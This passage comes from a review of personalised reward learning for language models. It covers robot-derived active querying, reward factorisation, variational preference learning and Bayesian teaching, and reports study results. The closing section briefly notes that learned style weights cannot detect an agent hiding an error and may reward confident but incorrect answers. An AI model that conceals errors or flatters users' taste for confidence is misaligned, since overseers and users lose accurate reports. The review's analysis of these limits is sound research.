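where p is the predicted probability that the user picks the first answer. This is close to the last-layer approximation that *RewardUQ* tested, except that each past answer counts in proportion to p(1 − p). An answer to an even choice counts 0.25, and one to an almost certain choice counts about 0.02. The program looks for the direction in which the weights are least certain, then has a language model generate one answer that scores high in that direction and one that scores low. Sadigh and colleagues' driving program also composed its own questions.

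| Step | Robot studies | Reward factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Features | An engineer lists them | A network learns them from many people's comparisons |
| Belief about the person | Samples from a distribution over weights | The best-fitting weights and, in Shenfeld and colleagues' method, a region of plausible ones |
| Choice of question | Volume removal, later information gain | Shenfeld and colleagues pick the pair with the most uncertain reward gap |
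| Use of the reward | A planner finds a new motion | A program steers or selects answers without retraining the language model |

Unlike information gain, the rule does not account for how hard a question is to answer. It avoids the worst flaw of volume removal, since two identical answers have ψ = 0 and score zero. But Zhao and Jun's objection to G-optimal designs applies, because the rule may select a question about a wide gap whose sign is already clear.

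In simulation, 15 questions chosen this way taught the program as much as more than 40 random ones. Gleave and Irving found no such benefit when they fine-tuned whole reward models. The obvious difference is that here only a few weights were unknown. This supports part of the objection to transfer, because the robot researchers' way of choosing questions works on text when someone first restores the small feature space it depended on.

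The number of questions needed also depends on how varied the users are. Shenfeld and colleagues learned eight base functions from simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. Estimating eight weights to one part in ten would take about 26 bits, more than 15 answers can supply. But telling apart the 84 possible users takes only 6.4 bits. On a second, more varied set of simulated users, the benefit of adding base functions levelled off at about six when each new user gave 40 answers.

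The researchers then tried the base functions from the 84 simulated users on 28 real people, all volunteers who were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The breakdown of results covers 25 of them. Each volunteer answered 15 chosen questions, then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. They preferred the personalised answers 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent). Palan and colleagues also asked each person 15 questions in their Fetch study, but they used only three features, which they had chosen to suit the task.

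For each person, the program selected the highest-scoring answer from revisions of GPT-4o's answer in many random styles. The study did not compare this with using a single reward for everybody to select from the same revisions. Some of the advantage could therefore come from a style that most of these volunteers liked, rather than from learning what each one wanted.

### Asking people to choose or to explain

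The clarifying questions discussed earlier settle what a user means by a single request, while Shenfeld and colleagues' questions are meant to reveal preferences that hold across requests. A simpler way to learn such preferences is to ask the user to write them down.

PRISM contains conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants also wrote instructions for their ideal chatbot, so these instructions can be compared with preferences learned from people's choices between answers. Answers that followed the instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9 per cent of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues' method reached 76.7 per cent after five choices and 80.2 per cent after ten. This fits the robot researchers' view that people often can't state what they want but can recognise it. However, a language model judged the answers, playing each participant from a profile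 that included the same written instructions, and the participants themselves might have judged differently.

Choosing between responses also takes less skill than writing an instruction, but each choice gives the program less information. "Please be concise" states a preference that might take several comparisons to isolate. None of these experiments combined the two methods, although a written instruction could provide a prior for the comparisons to refine, much as a demonstration did in DemPref.

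### Inferring the user with a network

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) models a user's reward with two networks, without assuming that it is a weighted sum. The first, the encoder, takes several of the user's comparisons and outputs a bell-shaped probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that describes her. The second computes the reward r(s,z) of a state or answer s for a user described by z. Training adjusts both networks to predict people's choices, with a penalty that keeps the distribution over z close to a standard starting distribution. "Variational" refers to this method of approximating a belief that would be too hard to compute exactly.

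Because the encoder returns a distribution, the program can select questions by information gain. Poddar and colleagues explicitly borrow this rule from robotics, citing Bıyık and Sadigh's batch method and Bıyık and colleagues' later work. The method also has the familiar problem that comparisons don't fix a common scale for different users' rewards. Training one policy for all users goes badly if some users' rewards are far larger than others'. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced the reward for each state with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

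The first tests of the method used simulated control tasks in which users wanted different things. In one, an agent had to cross a maze to a goal of the user's preferred colour. A policy trained on a single shared reward went to the wrong place, while the personalised policy did about as well as one that was given the goal. Choosing questions by information gain gave the same performance with half as many answers.

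With language models, Poddar and colleagues measured only how well the reward model predicted choices. One dataset had two simulated users, one who preferred helpful answers and one who preferred honest ones. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the personalised reward predicted 76 per cent of choices correctly, against 47 per cent for a shared reward. The dataset left out pairs of answers on which both users agreed, so a shared reward could hardly do better than chance. With the much smaller GPT-2, accuracy fell from 75 per cent with two kinds of user to 61 per cent with four.

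Poddar and colleagues borrowed an algorithm directly from robotics that chooses questions by information gain. It worked on simulated robots, and they suggest using it to question users of language models, but they didn't try it. Shenfeld and colleagues used a similar algorithm to choose questions for language-model users, and it worked on text. They developed it from research on bandits, however, and cite none of the robot studies on active querying.

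### Do the methods work for real people?

Bose and colleagues compared their method with a shared reward and with Poddar and colleagues' method, on simulated and real users. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the choices of people outside its training data.

| Users | Comparisons from each new user | Shared reward | Poddar and colleagues | Bose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
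| Simulated, very different from one another | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, fairly similar | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Paid raters of Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons from each earlier rater | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| The same raters, 150 comparisons from each earlier rater | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Each simulated user's reward was a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, so the assumption behind factorisation was true by construction, as it was in the robot simulations. The simulated results therefore provide little evidence about whether real people fit the model.

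The results for real people are better evidence. On PRISM, about four comparisons per person gave a gain of ten points over the shared reward. With the Reddit raters, the gain was six points when shared data was scarce and fell to about two with 50% more of it. The shared data came from only 20 raters and the test used 20 others, so individual habits could have affected the result. Some of what looks like personalisation with little data may come from learning common preferences more efficiently.

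Both factorisation studies found that the encoder gains little from additional answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' simulations, Poddar and colleagues' encoder method had a win rate of 78 per cent after five answers and 80 per cent after both 10 and 20, while Shenfeld and colleagues' own method rose from 77 to 83 and then 85 per cent. Bose and colleagues found that more examples hardly changed the encoder's description of a user. Refitting a few weights applies the same formula to every new answer, whereas an encoder must have learned how to use extra answers. Both teams were testing a rival's method, though Shenfeld and colleagues gave each method the same number of tuning experiments.

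Bose and colleagues report no win rates because they did not generate personalised answers for people to judge. They note that the people in an existing dataset are no longer available to rate new answers, and that language-model judges tend to favour majority tastes. Their method also learned from whatever comparisons the data contained, without selecting which questions to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two lines of work, factorisation and variational inference.

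### Teaching a language model to update its beliefs

In the work so far, a separate program infers the user's weights, but a language model could infer them itself from the conversation. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* and found that Google's Gemma 2 did not do this well, since its performance stayed constant as it received more information about the user.

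The remedy in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task small enough for exact calculation. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then sees which one the user prefers. Each flight has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's weight on each feature is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows at most 625 combinations. A program can therefore hold a probability for every combination, update it by Bayes' rule and recommend the flight with the highest expected reward. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes training the language model to mimic the predictions of this optimal program.

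The program often recommends the wrong flight because it has limited evidence. Identifying one of 625 equally likely combinations takes 9.3 bits, and each choice among three flights provides at most 1.6. Before its last recommendation, the program has seen four choices, which provide at most 6.3 bits. An alternative is to train the language model on the flight the user actually preferred, which is always the right answer.

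Training on users' true choices worked less well than training on the program's recommendations. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) re-examined two versions of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The version trained on recommendations agreed with the program 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on true choices 69 per cent. The original model was near the chance level of 33 per cent. A likely reason for the gap between the trained versions is that the program's recommendation depends only on what the conversation has revealed. If the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a user wants the cheapest flight, the program recommends that flight every time, while the true choice differs in 30 per cent of cases for reasons the model can't see.

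Agreement alone doesn't show that the model keeps a belief about the user, a problem the studies of clarifying questions also left open. Because the correct belief is known in the flight task, Tsvilodub and colleagues could look for it in the language model's internal activity. They trained linear predictors to estimate the program's probabilities for each weight from that activity. The predictions became accurate in the middle layers of both trained versions, more so in the one that had imitated the program, but not in the original model.

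They also intervened on this activity. Giving the imitating model a different starting belief about the user partly changed its recommendations in the expected direction. Transferring the imitating model's beliefs into the version trained on true choices made that version agree with the program more, though still less than the imitating model did. The belief therefore at least partly affects what the model does, which is stronger evidence of reward uncertainty inside a language model than any of the results on clarifying questions.

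Tsvilodub and colleagues tested a model's beliefs about a user's preferences only in flight recommendation, a task with four named features and a user who always picks the flight with the highest reward. Their results do not show that a model would form such beliefs about a user's taste in essays, where nobody has listed the features. The assistant also doesn't choose its questions, and it learns from whichever flights are on offer.

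### Language models as a source of robot features

Language models can also help with reward learning in robots. When a robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, someone has to choose those features, and a language model can suggest many of the things people usually care about in a setting such as a kitchen.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give a language model a limited part in this decision. A simulated robot arm carries coffee or a kitchen utensil through a scene with eight candidate features. Four matter, such as distance from a person, and four are distractions, such as distance from an apple. The robot starts from demonstrations, in which people tend to attend to some features and neglect others. An existing method detects the neglected features from the demonstrations, and the language model uses the task description to estimate how likely each feature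 is to be irrelevant.

The robot then adjusts its belief before asking any questions. It keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and starts with weights near zero on those that the language model labels irrelevant. It then chooses comparisons by the usual information-gain rule, which now leads it to ask about the neglected features. In simulation, the resulting behaviour scored 13 per cent higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11 per cent higher after ten. Using only the language model's part of the adjustment also beat the standard method, but by less.

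Twelve people then answered ten questions per task in each of four conditions. The adjusted belief improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which neglected feature to focus on (p < 0.001 for each). The researchers supplied the correct classification of the features, so the study tested the questions and explanations but not the language model's ability to classify features.

Ruling out four of eight features reduces the information needed from about 26 bits to 13. If the language model wrongly rules out a feature, the robot has a milder form of the missing-feature problem, because the feature's weight starts near zero but can still move if enough answers contradict it. The explanations weaken this safeguard. When people follow an instruction to compare the motions only by their distance from a person, the robot can't learn from their answers about a feature it has wrongly ruled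 out.

Merker and colleagues assume that a list of candidate features already exists. They mention that a language model could produce the list from a description of the task, citing Peng and others (2024), but they don't test this. They also cite MAPLE (2025), a framework that uses language models to select questions and make them easier to answer.

### People who do not fit the shared functions

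A base learned from many people can represent a new user only if her preferences are a combination of theirs. Suppose Dana judges the three pairs from the earlier table and cares only about whether an answer cites sources. Pair 3 is the only one whose answers differ in this. Her true reward gaps are 0, 0 and 4, so she chooses at random in the first two pairs and picks the first answer in the third 98 per cent of the time.

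No combination of Ana's and Ben's rows gives these gaps. With equal numbers of answers to each pair, the best fit gives Dana a weight of one-third on each row, which predicts that she will choose the first answer 66 per cent of the time in every pair. The fitted weights represent mild tastes that Dana doesn't have and leave out her actual taste. More answers would only reduce the uncertainty in these weights, without correcting the error.

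Something like this may have happened in the study with volunteers, where some preferred the personalised answers nearly every time and others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of attributes contained nothing that mattered to the second group. Bose and colleagues also require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. If every base function favours polite answers to some degree, no permitted set of weights can describe a user who prefers bluntness.

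More base functions would help, but each adds a weight that the new user's answers have to determine. They also require more data from people who differ from the majority. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs many people to judge the same pairs, but real datasets seldom have this overlap. Even for PRISM, the researchers had to add judgements from simulated participants, who may not include the unusual people that the base functions miss.

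The preferences in these studies are also mostly a matter of style. The seven attributes used in the study with volunteers were length, formality, humour, politeness, enthusiasm, confidence and how engaging the answer was. Learning them makes a chatbot more pleasant to use, but none of them measures whether an answer is true or whether an agent has hidden an error. Lang and colleagues' rater with the silent log makes her mistake because she lacks information, not because she has unusual tastes, so a personal set of weights would reproduce it.

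Personal weights could make some problems worse. A user who regularly picks the more confident of two answers will get a positive weight on confidence, whether or not the confident answers are correct. With a shared reward, other people's choices may partly offset hers. In Poddar and colleagues' dataset, one simulated user values helpfulness and the other honesty, and the reward model learns this difference as a preference. Comparison data can't settle whether a developer should let a user turn down the weight on honesty.
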